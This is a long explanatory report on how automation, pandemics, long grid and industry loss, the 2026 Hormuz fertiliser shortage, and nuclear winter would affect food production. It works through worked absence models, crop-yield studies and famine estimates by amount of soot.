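Hardly any studies compare more automated plants or farms with less automated ones of the same kind, so the evidence is indirect. Chicken plants use machines for much of the killing, plucking and gutting, because the birds are small and uniform, while beef plants rely more on workers with knives. Chicken plants also lost far less output than beef plants. Cooper and colleagues mention automation as one possible reason, along with lower worker density and the plants' locations, but they couldn't test any of these with their data. They add that chicken plants may have kept running despite infections because the birds soon grow too large to process.

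Slaughter counts also exclude the work done after slaughter. A robotics researcher told The National Provisioner, a meat-industry magazine, that deboning is the most labour-intensive job in a poultry plant and that workers cannot do it at a distance from each other. A plant with too few deboners could still slaughter its usual number of birds and sell more of them whole.

Advocates of automation often point to Denmark. The Counter's *Will Covid-19 outbreaks in meatpacking plants spur the rise of the bot butcher?* contrasts the American outbreaks with a highly automated Danish Crown pork plant in Horsens, where it says fewer than 10 of 8,000 workers had tested positive. The 8,000 appears to be the company's workforce across several sites. The Counter also credits Denmark's early lockdown and public health care. In August 2020, Danish Crown had to close another slaughterhouse in Ringsted after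 more than 100 people connected with it tested positive.

*Comparative resilience of US and EU meat processing to the Covid19 pandemic* (2023) finds that cattle and pig slaughter was less resilient in the United States than in the European Union. The two differed in sick pay, plant size and infection rates as well as machinery, so machinery alone may not explain the difference in resilience. Infections are probably fewer where fewer people stand side by side, but how much output automation saved is unknown.

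### An example with 40% of staff absent

Government plans for pandemics often assume that up to 40% of workers will be absent, according to Domestic Preparedness, an American publication for emergency managers. Suppose each worker has a 40% chance of being away on any given day, independently of the others. A manual line employs ten interchangeable workers and needs six for normal output. With fewer than six, output falls in proportion, so three workers produce half the normal amount. An automated line employs two technicians and needs one.

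The chance that exactly k of the ten manual workers turn up is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from ten. At least six turn up on 63% of days. Including the slower days, the line averages 90% of full output, and it stops only when all ten are away, about one day in 9,500. The automated line stops whenever both technicians are away, which happens on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of days. It runs at full speed on the others, so it averages 84%.

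With a third technician, the automated line stops on 6.4% of days (0.4³) and its average output rises to 94%. That is higher than the manual line's average, but the automated line still stops completely far more often.

In practice, workers tend to be absent at the same time. *Transmission and Control of SARS-CoV-2 in the Food Production Sector* describes an American pork plant that asked everyone who shared a household or a car with a suspected case to isolate at the same time. If the two technicians share a car and are always absent together, their line stops on 40% of days. If the ten manual workers travel in five such pairs, their average output falls only from 90% to 86%.

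| Staff | Average output | Days stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ten manual workers, independent | 90% | 0.01% |
| Ten manual workers in five pairs | 86% | 1% |
| Two technicians, independent | 84% | 16% |
| Two technicians sharing a car | 60% | 40% |
| Three technicians, independent | 94% | 6% |
| Three technicians, two sharing a car | 84% | 16% |

The manual line does well in this example because any worker can do any job. If each of its six posts instead needed a specialist whom nobody could replace, all six specialists would turn up on only about 5% of days (0.6⁶). Real slaughter lines fall between these cases, so teaching workers each other's jobs can matter as much as the choice between people and machines.

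The automated line's weakness would be hard to notice in an ordinary year. With 5% of staff absent, both technicians would be away on 0.25% of days, less than one working day a year. The example also treats each day's absences as independent, but a technician who catches a virus may be away for ten days. Stoppages would then be long, and a cold store with three days' stock could cover only the start of each one.

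### The skills people lose

The example assumes that a technician who turns up can keep the line running. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) questioned that kind of assumption in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can because they think operators are unreliable, and then leave operators the jobs the designers couldn't automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

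Taking over an automated process requires skills that operators get little chance to practise while the automation is running. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature or flow rate smoothly, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the job requires more skill than normal operation did. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, whereas someone who answers an alarm has to start without that knowledge.

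Watching is difficult as well, because people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In a cold store, for example, the controller might run a compressor longer and longer as refrigerant leaks out. The food stays cold until the compressor can no longer keep up, and by then there is little time for repairs.

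Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice at work. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

Later research on pilots supports part of this argument. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. When a cyberattack stopped computers at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants switched to manual work with help from retired employees who remembered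 the old procedures.

Few tests in food businesses are as direct, but earlier failures suggest where lost skill would matter. Shop staff who disconnected their freezers in 2026 needed almost no skill to read a thermometer. Milking by hand takes a lot of skill, and a cow that has only been milked by a robot may not stand still even for a skilled milker. In field work, the lack of row markers on wide planters can matter more than lost skill.

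Diagnosis may be the hardest skill to replace in a barn where sensors now detect udder infections. A farmer who learned before the robot came can still examine an udder, but a successor may have had much less practice. Bainbridge's argument also applies to manual work. A worker who has made the same cut on a manual slaughter line for ten years may not know how to butcher a whole animal.

In a pandemic, the people with the old skills may be the ones who are absent, a problem Bainbridge did not discuss. COVID-19 was most dangerous to older people, who are also the most likely to remember how a farm or factory worked before automation.

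### If a much deadlier disease spread

COVID-19 killed only a small share of the food workforce. *Farmer and farm worker illnesses and deaths from COVID-19* estimates that by March 2021 about 9.6% of American farmers had caught it and 0.18% had died. A disease that killed a large share of the people it infected could also keep many healthy workers at home.

During the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, fewer than three in 1,000 Liberians caught the disease, but rice yields fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* and attribute the drop largely to fear of infection. Liberian rice depends heavily on hand labour, so an American wheat farm would not necessarily lose as much, but its deliveries and repairs would still depend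 on people willing to leave home.

*How resilient is the United States' food system to pandemics?* (Huff, Beyeler and colleagues, 2015) used a supply-chain simulation to estimate that losing more than 25% of the available labour could cause widespread food shortages. In the median results, supply fell short by 50% or more for months at a time. COVID-19 did not test this threshold, because labour shortages in American agriculture averaged only 1.9%. The slump in meat production shows that one part of the chain can temporarily lose a third of its output without causing hunger, but Americans had plenty of other food at the time.

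Mulhall and colleagues, some of whom work for the research charity Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), focus on the first three months. They suppose that in that time factories could increase production of protective equipment and more people could return to work. Few parts of the food supply could run unattended for that long.

The dairy farm in the power-cut example has 180 cows and three milking robots. Even with mains power, somebody has to change the robots' milk filters at least once a day. The rubber liners that grip the teats typically last about 2,500 milkings, or 17 days at 150 milkings a day, so each robot would need about five new sets in three months. A tank that holds two or three days' milk would need 30 to 45 tanker visits in that time. Feed, detergent and tractor diesel also have to arrive by lorry, and somebody has to treat sick cows and help with difficult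 calvings.

Georgia Tech researchers have tested robots that monitor and disinfect poultry houses, but The National Provisioner reported that people still had to pick up dead birds and eggs from the floor. After six or seven weeks, a crew normally catches the broilers and takes them to a slaughterhouse. If either is unavailable, the birds will keep growing and overcrowd the house, even if automated feeding and ventilation work perfectly.

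Dry grain needs far less attention than milk or fresh meat. A household of four could get most of its calories for three months from about 220 kg of grain and beans, which a lorry could deliver in one visit. Milk and fresh meat would need dozens of deliveries, each bringing drivers and shop workers into contact with others. In a very deadly pandemic, a stock of dry food might therefore do more than robots to reduce the number of people who have to go out to work.

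All these systems also need electricity, water and telephones. Mulhall and colleagues warn that one infection in a power-grid control room can send the whole shift into quarantine, so a company without good plans could run out of operators within weeks. Nuclear reactors need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, which brings hundreds of specialists together, and between one in eight and one in six reactors would be due in any three months. Data centres have backup generators, but those without priority contracts might not get fuel for them. If the grid failed, the pandemic would also cause a long power cut.

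### Protecting workers instead of replacing them

Ordinary disposable masks might not protect indoor workers well enough from a disease as contagious as measles, so Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many stronger respirators the United States would need. These include hoods with powered air supplies and elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. The team estimated that there are 27 million vital workers, meaning people whom society can't do without and who can't work from home. Of these, 5.7 million would work in food and agriculture in the leanest scenario.

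Equipping all the vital workers would take about 33 million respirators (range 16 to 65 million), including replacements. The country could quickly mobilise about 7.1 million (range 4.2 to 12 million), roughly a fifth of that number. Both estimates are very uncertain, but even the lowest figure for need exceeds the highest figure for supply. Public, hospital and military stockpiles hold only about 1.5 million of the available respirators. Most of the others belong to private businesses, so a government would need a way to collect respirators from places such as paint shops and give them to people in food plants.

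Buying the respirators in advance would be fairly cheap. Mulhall and colleagues assume that elastomeric respirators cost $25 to $50 each, so 33 million would cost $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion, plus storage, filters and fitting. By comparison, Azzam reports that the US Department of Agriculture committed over $4 billion to strengthening the food supply chain after the 2020 disruptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that organisations receiving federal preparedness money should have at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee.

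Cleaner air could protect a whole room, including people whose masks don't fit. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* (Henry, Bulut and colleagues, 2025) simulates 90 days at a food plant with 103 workers. In the simulation, masks, face shields and air filters together prevented many infections at a modest cost. However, the researchers lacked data on this combination and assumed it cut transmission at work by 80%, so the simulation doesn't show that real equipment would do as well. For an extreme pandemic, Mulhall and colleagues think workplaces would need at least ten times as much clean air per person as a leading current standard requires.

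Too little testing at a plant can backfire. In Henry and colleagues' simulation, testing everyone at every shift stopped outbreaks early but was expensive. Testing only some workers could send many of them home without catching infections fast enough to stop the outbreak. The plant then lost staff to both isolation and illness.

Some employers could house workers on site. During COVID-19, crews at some water works, grid control centres and factories lived at work for up to a month, and in some cases a second crew isolated at home before replacing them. Henry and colleagues' simulation also favours shared housing, but only because they assume that residents have no contact with the outside community. In practice, migrant farm workers in crowded, unsanitary housing suffered more infections and preventable deaths. Mulhall and colleagues therefore recommend strict housing standards, generous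 pay and protection from exploitation. Sick pay also matters, because a worker who can't afford to stay at home may infect the rest of the shift.

Automation could make these protections easier to provide, because a plant with fewer workers needs fewer respirators and beds. Ten technicians could live in a few trailers in the car park, while a slaughterhouse with 1,000 workers would need several hotels. But the technicians would have to know one another's jobs, and the plant would need to split them into crews that work and live separately, so that one infection couldn't leave it with no one able to work.

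## Farming after a long loss of electricity and industry

A global catastrophic infrastructure loss has never happened, so estimates of harvests without electricity and industry are based on models, pre-industrial farming, and smaller disruptions such as the 2026 fertiliser shortage.

### How grids could stay down for years

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) considers four possible causes of a long loss of electricity and industry: severe solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that power workers stay at home.

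A solar storm drives slowly changing electric currents through long power lines and into the large transformers at their ends. The currents can overheat a transformer, but they also upset the grid's voltage, and protective switches may disconnect the lines before the heat does much damage. A storm blacked out Quebec this way in March 1989, and most of the power was back after about nine hours. If hundreds of transformers burned out instead, repairs could take years. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, which takes 12 to 24 months according to Moersdorf and colleagues, and the factories need electricity to build them.

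Experts disagree about whether a severe solar storm is more likely to damage many transformers or to cause voltage collapse. A 2008 workshop report from the US National Academies included an estimate that a very severe storm could put more than 300 large American transformers at risk, with a recovery of four to ten years. In 2012, the body that sets reliability rules for North American grids concluded that voltage collapse was more likely than widespread transformer damage. Estimates of how often such storms occur also vary. Riley (2012) put the chance of one as strong as the 1859 storm at 12% per decade, while Moriña and colleagues (2019) put it below 2%.

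A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics across a continent, followed by a slower pulse that affects power lines much as a solar storm does. Moersdorf and colleagues write that one explosion could affect the entire contiguous United States. In 2019, the power industry's research institute, EPRI, instead expected a blackout across several states, with damage to few large transformers.

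Cyberattacks on power grids have so far caused only short outages. In December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. To cause a long worldwide outage, an attack would have to damage equipment in many differently built grids at once. A pandemic could shut grids down more gradually, as they ran short of staff.

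There is no reliable estimate of the chance that grids worldwide would stay down for a year, but a regional outage is much more likely. Florian Jehn, one of Moersdorf's co-authors, told Advanced Science News (*Just how secure is the global food supply?*, 2024) that many of the study's worst predictions wouldn't come true if power returned within a few months, because factories could start making fuel and fertiliser again.

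### What farms would run out of

Refineries, pipelines and filling stations need electricity, so farmers would have only the fuel already in storage. Moersdorf and colleagues use an estimate of 147 million tonnes of diesel (in oil equivalent). Farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the diesel would last about 16 months if farmers got all of it. But at normal rates of use, the world would burn it in five or six weeks. Governments would have to stop most other uses within days, while telephones and payment systems were down.

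Factories make nitrogen fertiliser by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, at high pressure. These factories stop without power, and so do those that make pesticides. Electric pumps no longer bring water to irrigated fields, though canals that run downhill still work. A tractor that still has diesel can stop working for lack of a filter, belt, tyre or bearing.

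Moersdorf and colleagues turned this chain into assumptions about two phases:

| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery | As normal | None |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | About 12% of normal | None |
| Pesticides | About 10% of normal | None |
| Manure | Only from working cattle | Only from working cattle |
| Irrigation with powered pumps | None | None |

The 12% comes from a forecast, not from measured stocks. The forecast was that farmers would use 119 million tonnes of nitrogen in 2020 and that supply would exceed this demand by 14.5 million tonnes. Actual stocks would be much larger just before spring sowing than just after, so the amount available could depend heavily on the date of the disaster. The manure would replace little of the missing nitrogen. The study assumes one working animal for every five hectares and about 40 kg of nitrogen a year from each, which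 comes to 8 kg per hectare, while American corn fields typically receive around 160 kg.

### How the yield model works

No modern country has suddenly lost all its industry, so Moersdorf and colleagues compared places that use different amounts of industrial inputs. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 km across at the equator. For each cell they collected the yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat, as well as data on farm inputs, climate and soil. Most of the data describe conditions between 2005 and 2015. They then fitted this equation separately for each crop:

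ln(y) = β₀ + β₁N + β₂P + β₃I + β₄M + climate and soil terms

Here y is the expected yield, N is nitrogen from fertiliser and manure, P is pesticide use, I is the irrigated share of the land, and M is 1 if the land is farmed with machines and 0 if not. The β values measure how strongly each factor is associated with higher yields.

Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects of separate losses multiply. If losing irrigation alone would cut a yield by 40% and losing machinery alone would cut it by 20%, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the original yield. The fitted effects differed by crop. Lowering a single factor from its highest to its lowest level reduced yields by 40% for maize (irrigation), 45% for wheat (nitrogen) and 36% for soybeans (machinery).

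The researchers had no world map of farm machinery, so they used a map of tillage methods from around 2005. Deep ploughing usually takes heavy machines, so they counted a map cell as mechanised if its main tillage method suggested the use of machines. They assumed that machines also did the sowing and harvesting in those cells.

They fitted the equation to 80% of the cells and tested it on the rest. The fit was good by the usual standards for such models, best for maize and worst for soybeans, but predictions for single cells can still be far off. Replacing today's inputs with those in the two phases gave these average losses:

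| Crop | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well in the first year because bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall much more once the machines stop. Rice looks resilient in the later years partly because the equation implies that its yields would rise by more than 10% without any pesticides, which the researchers suspect reflects problems in the data.

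Losses are largest where farming is most industrial. In North America and Oceania they grow from about 30% in the first year to 48% later, and in Europe and South America from about 25% to 44%. In Asia and Africa they change little between the two phases, averaging 32% and 26% respectively. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%. The African figure is among the least certain, because the researchers dropped many African grid cells that lacked data on machinery or pesticides.

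### Why the real losses could be smaller or larger

Moersdorf and colleagues may have overestimated the loss, because they compared the yield their model predicts without industry with the yield farmers actually had around 2010. Suppose a field produces 10 tonnes per hectare, but the model would predict 8 with industrial inputs and 5 without them. The study would record a loss of 5 tonnes, although the missing inputs explain only 3. On poor land the model tends to predict too high a yield, but where it predicted a gain, the researchers counted no change. This removed many errors that would have reduced the average loss but kept those that increased it.

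The equation also unrealistically assumes that each extra kilogram of nitrogen fertiliser adds slightly more yield than the one before, whereas in a real field the first kilograms add the most and the last ones add little. For the most heavily fertilised wheat, it implies that cutting nitrogen to 12% reduces the yield by 41%, almost as much as the 45% reduction from cutting it to zero. The true loss in the first year would probably be smaller, and the drop when the last fertiliser ran out would be larger. The model also leaves out new crop rotations and other ways to adapt.

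Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. Places that farm without machines today have the skills, ploughs, trained animals and suitable seed to do it. An Iowa farm that lost its diesel would have almost none of these. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from hybrids yields less. In the model, farmers also plant as much land as before, fuel and fertiliser reach them, and every place gets the same percentage of its usual fertiliser.

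Moersdorf and colleagues expect the real losses to exceed their estimates because most of the factors they left out would reduce yields further. That seems right for the later years, mainly because farmers without machines could not plant all their land. It is less clear for the first year, when the loss could be smaller than estimated if governments got diesel to farmers in time.

### The fertiliser shortage of 2026

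A much smaller disruption began on 28 February 2026, when war between Iran, Israel and the United States closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Arita, Wang and Glauber (2026), in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, report that the closure put about a third of seaborne fertiliser trade at risk. It blocked about 21 million tonnes a year of export capacity for urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser. Urea is 46% nitrogen, so this amounts to nearly 10 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, about 8% of what the world's farmers use.

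The shortage spread through the supply chain. The Gulf provides nearly half of the world's traded sulphur, which factories need to make phosphate fertiliser, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). Fertiliser factories elsewhere ran short of Gulf gas, and Bangladesh shut four of its five, the Institute for Energy Research reports. By the end of October, fertiliser exports from the Middle East had fallen by 70% (Rahman, 2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*).

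The World Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026) shows that its fertiliser price index fell by 22% in the third quarter and fell further in October, reversing the whole spring surge. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026) found in September that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, but the sulphur shortage was keeping phosphate scarce and expensive.

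The effect on the world's grain harvest has been small so far. On 4 December the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast 3,000 million tonnes of cereals for 2026, 1.7% less than the year before. The fertiliser shortage explains only part of that decline, and nobody knows how much, because bad weather and fighting around the Black Sea also affected farming. Many farmers had probably bought their fertiliser before the strait closed. The 2027 harvest will be a better test, since fertiliser and fuel costs are already discouraging planting in several large producing countries, according to FAO.

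Poor farmers have suffered much more than these totals show. Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, estimated that rich countries and heavily subsidised markets such as India could use 10 to 15% less fertiliser with little effect on yields, but that even small cuts could cause large losses in poorer countries (Arab News' *Fertilizer costs to climb 30% as shipping disruptions strain global farming*). Farmers who use little fertiliser lose more yield for each kilogram they cut. A UN official said in November that farmers in Nepal could no longer afford fertiliser, and that 45 million people could face severe food insecurity if farmers kept missing planting seasons (Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

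The small fall in the harvest is consistent with the idea that modest cuts in fertiliser do little harm on well-fertilised land, but it is weak evidence about the effect of an 88% cut. In 2026, factories outside the Gulf kept making fertiliser, ships could deliver it to buyers who could pay, and tractors and irrigation pumps still worked.

### How much industry a nuclear war would destroy

Some disasters would destroy only part of the world's industry, making them more severe than a closed strait but less severe than a worldwide loss of electricity. In *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024) estimated the industrial damage from two possible wars. They combined the area that each warhead would destroy with a map of industrial sites, then fitted a curve to seven past disruptions to estimate the further losses among surviving factories that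 could no longer get supplies.

If India and Pakistan each fired 85 warheads of 15 kilotons at the other's cities, industrial output would fall by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan. In a war between the United States and Russia, 2,030 Russian warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons would reduce US industrial output by about 58%. The researchers assumed proportionally similar damage in Russia. With the effects on trade, this war would reduce the world's industrial output by at least 20%, and by more if it spread to other NATO countries or included high-altitude explosions.

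Seven cases are a small basis for a curve that has to cover a full-scale nuclear war. But if the estimate is roughly right, most of the world's industry would survive, so assuming no fertiliser, pesticides or fuel anywhere would be too pessimistic for this war alone. The location of the damage also matters, because Russia is one of the largest fertiliser exporters and the United States is the largest maize producer. Smoke from burning cities could also cut harvests far more than the loss of industry.

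In Existential Crunch's *End time economics*, Jehn doubts that the recoveries after 1945 are a good guide to recovery from a future war, because today's largest weapons are far more powerful. He notes that Japan and Germany recovered strongly, and that Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their populations in around ten years.

### Feeding everyone without industry

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion, although they assumed a worse harvest. They used historical yields to assume that productivity would fall by 60% and stay at that level. Japan's rice yield in 1870 was about 40% below the world average in 2000, and the American wheat yield in 1860 was about 70% below it.

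Cole and colleagues then assume that people would stop using edible crops for animal feed and fuel. People would also halve the share of food lost after harvest, now about 35%, by drying food over wood fires and harvesting more carefully. Beans and peas would supply nitrogen, and ash from waste wood would supply potassium. They calculate that with these changes, farming would meet 115% of human needs, or about 2,400 kcal per person per day.

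Cole and colleagues' inputs seem to give a lower figure than their published 115%. They put total food production at 3.8 billion tonnes of dry carbohydrate a year. After a 60% loss and the remaining waste, 1.25 billion tonnes would be left. At 4 kcal per gram, that is about 1,860 kcal a day for each of the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016. Leaving out the waste gives about 2,250 kcal, which is closer to the published figure. Conventional farming alone might therefore fall somewhat short. Cole and colleagues also list food sources they didn't count in the 115%, such as fishing from sailing ships, edible extracts from leaves, and new fields on cleared forest.

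The world average also hides large differences:

| Continent | Food per person without industry (kcal a day) | Months of stored food |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 |
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 |
| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 |
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 |

Africa has the smallest yield losses in Moersdorf's study but too little food per person here, because its yields are already low. Cole and colleagues propose moving 280 million people from Europe and 160 million from Africa, mostly to North America, on wind-powered ships that would carry grain on the return journey. They consider only what is technically possible, not politics or economics. Even if every country agreed, moving 440 million people across oceans without telephones or engines would be an enormous undertaking. A companion study, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*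 (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), concludes that people could also meet nearly everyone's need for water, shelter and transport.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Moersdorf and colleagues estimate how much food would grow, while Cole and colleagues estimate how many people a poor harvest could feed if everyone used it well. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, is an author of both studies and of the nuclear war study, so they are not independent. Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist who was not involved in them, told Advanced Science News that organic farming is not the solution and that farm households respond to economic incentives, not commands.

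### Sharing out a harvest that is 40% smaller

In a typical year people eat a little over 40% of the world's cereals directly and animals eat more than a third. The rest goes to fuel, industry and seed, or spoils. With FAO's harvest of 3,000 million tonnes, a 40% loss would leave 1,800 million. The table uses rounded shares and assumes that 300 million tonnes would still go to seed, spoilage and working animals:

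| Use (million tonnes) | Normal year | 40% less, same shares | 40% less, people first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,250 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Livestock | 1,100 | 660 | 0 |
| Fuel, industry, seed, spoilage, working animals | 650 | 390 | 300 |

If grain went to people first, they would have more of it than in a normal year. 1,500 million tonnes shared among 8.3 billion people would give each person about half a kilogram a day, or 1,680 kcal. Other plant foods normally supply about 1,100 kcal, so after the same 40% loss they would add 660. The total of 2,340 kcal is above the 2,100 that relief agencies plan for, though the diet would include little meat, milk or eggs.

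On these assumptions, the world could lose about 45% of its crops before the average fell below 2,100 kcal. With a 60% loss, the average would be about 1,450 kcal. The calculation leaves out soybeans now fed to animals and meat from slaughtered herds, which would raise the average, and waste in mills and homes, which would lower it.

Each month's delay in slaughtering livestock would use up about 90 million tonnes of grain, nearly as much as people normally eat in a month. But farmers have little reason to slaughter their herds and sell the feed if buyers can't pay. Without refrigeration, people would also have to dry or salt the meat, and slaughtering quickly would produce far more than they could preserve.

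The grain then has to reach people. A city of one million would need 500 tonnes a day, which 20 large lorries could deliver. Without diesel, wagons that each carried one tonne and covered 25 km a day would take eight days to make a round trip to grain 100 km away. The city would need 4,000 wagons, plus animals to pull them and feed for the animals. Boats could carry much more, but only to cities near water. People would also have to grind the grain by hand or with wind and water mills. Many cities could starve even if the world had enough food, and countries with a surplus might refuse to export it.

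### What automation adds to the loss

No published model appears to separate the effect of automation from that of ordinary mechanisation. Moersdorf and colleagues give the same value to a farm with a 50-year-old tractor and one with driverless machines. Their data were collected when far fewer farms had automated equipment, so the effect they measured is mostly that of ordinary tractors and harvesters. Cole and colleagues assume that no electrical machine works, so their model cannot measure a difference between automated and ordinary machines.

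Automation matters most in the first year, while there is still diesel, because simple and advanced tractors are equally useless once the fuel runs out. An old diesel engine with mechanical fuel injection can run without any computer, and a village mechanic can often repair it. A modern engine won't start without its control unit, and a farmer may not have access to the software needed to pair a replacement with the engine. If such faults kept a fifth of the machines idle at sowing time and a fifth of the land went unplanted, first-year wheat output would fall to 50% of normal, instead of the 63% that Moersdorf and colleagues predict.

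How many machines would fail depends on the disaster. A pandemic or a solar storm would not damage a tractor's electronics, but the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion might. In tests for a US congressional commission, most cars and lorries kept running through a simulated pulse, and nearly all that stalled could be restarted. Those vehicles were built in about 2003 or earlier and had far fewer electronics than today's tractors. The results suggest that Cole and colleagues' worst case, in which every unshielded device fails, is too pessimistic for vehicles, but they can't show whether a modern combine harvester would keep working.

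In later years the main difficulty would be replacing machines with people and animals. The world has enough cattle, about 1.4 billion, and 233 million could work all its cropland at 7.4 hectares each. But industrial countries have few cattle that have ever pulled anything, and hardly any yokes or animal-drawn ploughs. A 400-hectare grain farm that one or two people run today would need 54 working animals, a driver for each pair, and many more people at harvest. Cole and colleagues suggest making ploughs from scrap iron or wood, but think animal-drawn harvesting machines would probably take several years to become available.

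Automation makes it harder to return to farming without electricity or industry, mainly because it leaves fewer farmers and less of the older equipment. Most of that decline came from ordinary mechanisation, before satellite guidance existed. The skills of farming by hand survive on small farms, mostly in poorer countries, and those farmers could teach others if they could reach them. The failure of automated barns would matter less than in a short blackout, because people would slaughter most of the livestock anyway. However, birds could suffocate on the first day if ventilation fails, and people may not have time to butcher them for food.

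Some automated equipment could also help in the first year. A guided tractor that avoids a 5% overlap between passes uses about 5% less diesel, and a spreader that varies the dose could put scarce fertiliser where it adds the most yield. Both would need working satellites and correction signals, which would become less reliable without staff and power on the ground. Electric field machines that charge from solar panels could keep working after the diesel ran out, but there are still too few of them to feed many people, and no factory would be making new batteries or circuit boards for them.

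## Nuclear winter and food made without normal sunlight

Farmers would still have sunlight after a loss of industry, but in a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities could block most of it for years. Nuclear winter is the most studied form of abrupt sunlight reduction. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) cites a yearly chance of roughly 1% for nuclear war, about 0.01% for a volcanic eruption large enough to have similar effects, and 0.0001% for an asteroid or comet impact. Only some nuclear wars would burn enough cities to cause a nuclear winter.

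### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can set fire to buildings kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and knocking over stoves. If enough material burns close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air draws in wind from all sides. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but Nagasaki did not.

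The air rising from a large fire carries soot with it. Rain usually washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins 8 to 17 km up, has almost no rain, so soot there can stay for years. Sunlight also warms the soot, which heats the surrounding air and rises further with it. Scientists saw this happen to smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, though those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The nuclear war studies assume between 5 million and 150 million tonnes.

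Winds spread the soot around the world, including over countries that took no part in the war. The land cools within weeks, and rainfall drops because less water evaporates. Crops then grow too slowly to ripen before the first frost, or don't grow at all. Rivers and colleagues estimate that 150 million tonnes of soot would leave croplands 16°C colder on average by the end of the second year, with 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain and snow. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than today during the last ice age.

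### Famine by amount of soot

Xia and colleagues (2022) fed the results of climate simulations into models of crops and fisheries. They simulated five possible wars between India and Pakistan, and a sixth with attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three European countries:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
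| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The world's main crops would yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years with 5 million tonnes of soot, up to 50% fewer with 47 million, and about 90% fewer in the worst years with 150 million. Fish catches would fall less, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

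The figures in the last column depend heavily on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kcal a day and the rest nothing. If people instead ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone with up to 47 million tonnes of soot. This fits the earlier estimate that the world could lose about 45% of its crops before the average diet fell below 2,100 kcal. Up to that point, famine would happen mainly because food wasn't shared. With 150 million tonnes of soot, there would be far too little food even if it were shared equally.

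Other crop models give similar losses. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* that calorie production would fall by 23% with 16 million tonnes of soot, 53% with 47 million and 85% with 150 million. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, a Pennsylvania State University study of maize, puts the loss at 7% for the smallest war modelled and 80% for the largest. The team simulated maize at 38,572 locations, according to PreventionWeb. Soot also damages the ozone layer, and ScienceAlert reports that the extra ultraviolet light could reduce the maize harvest by another 7%.

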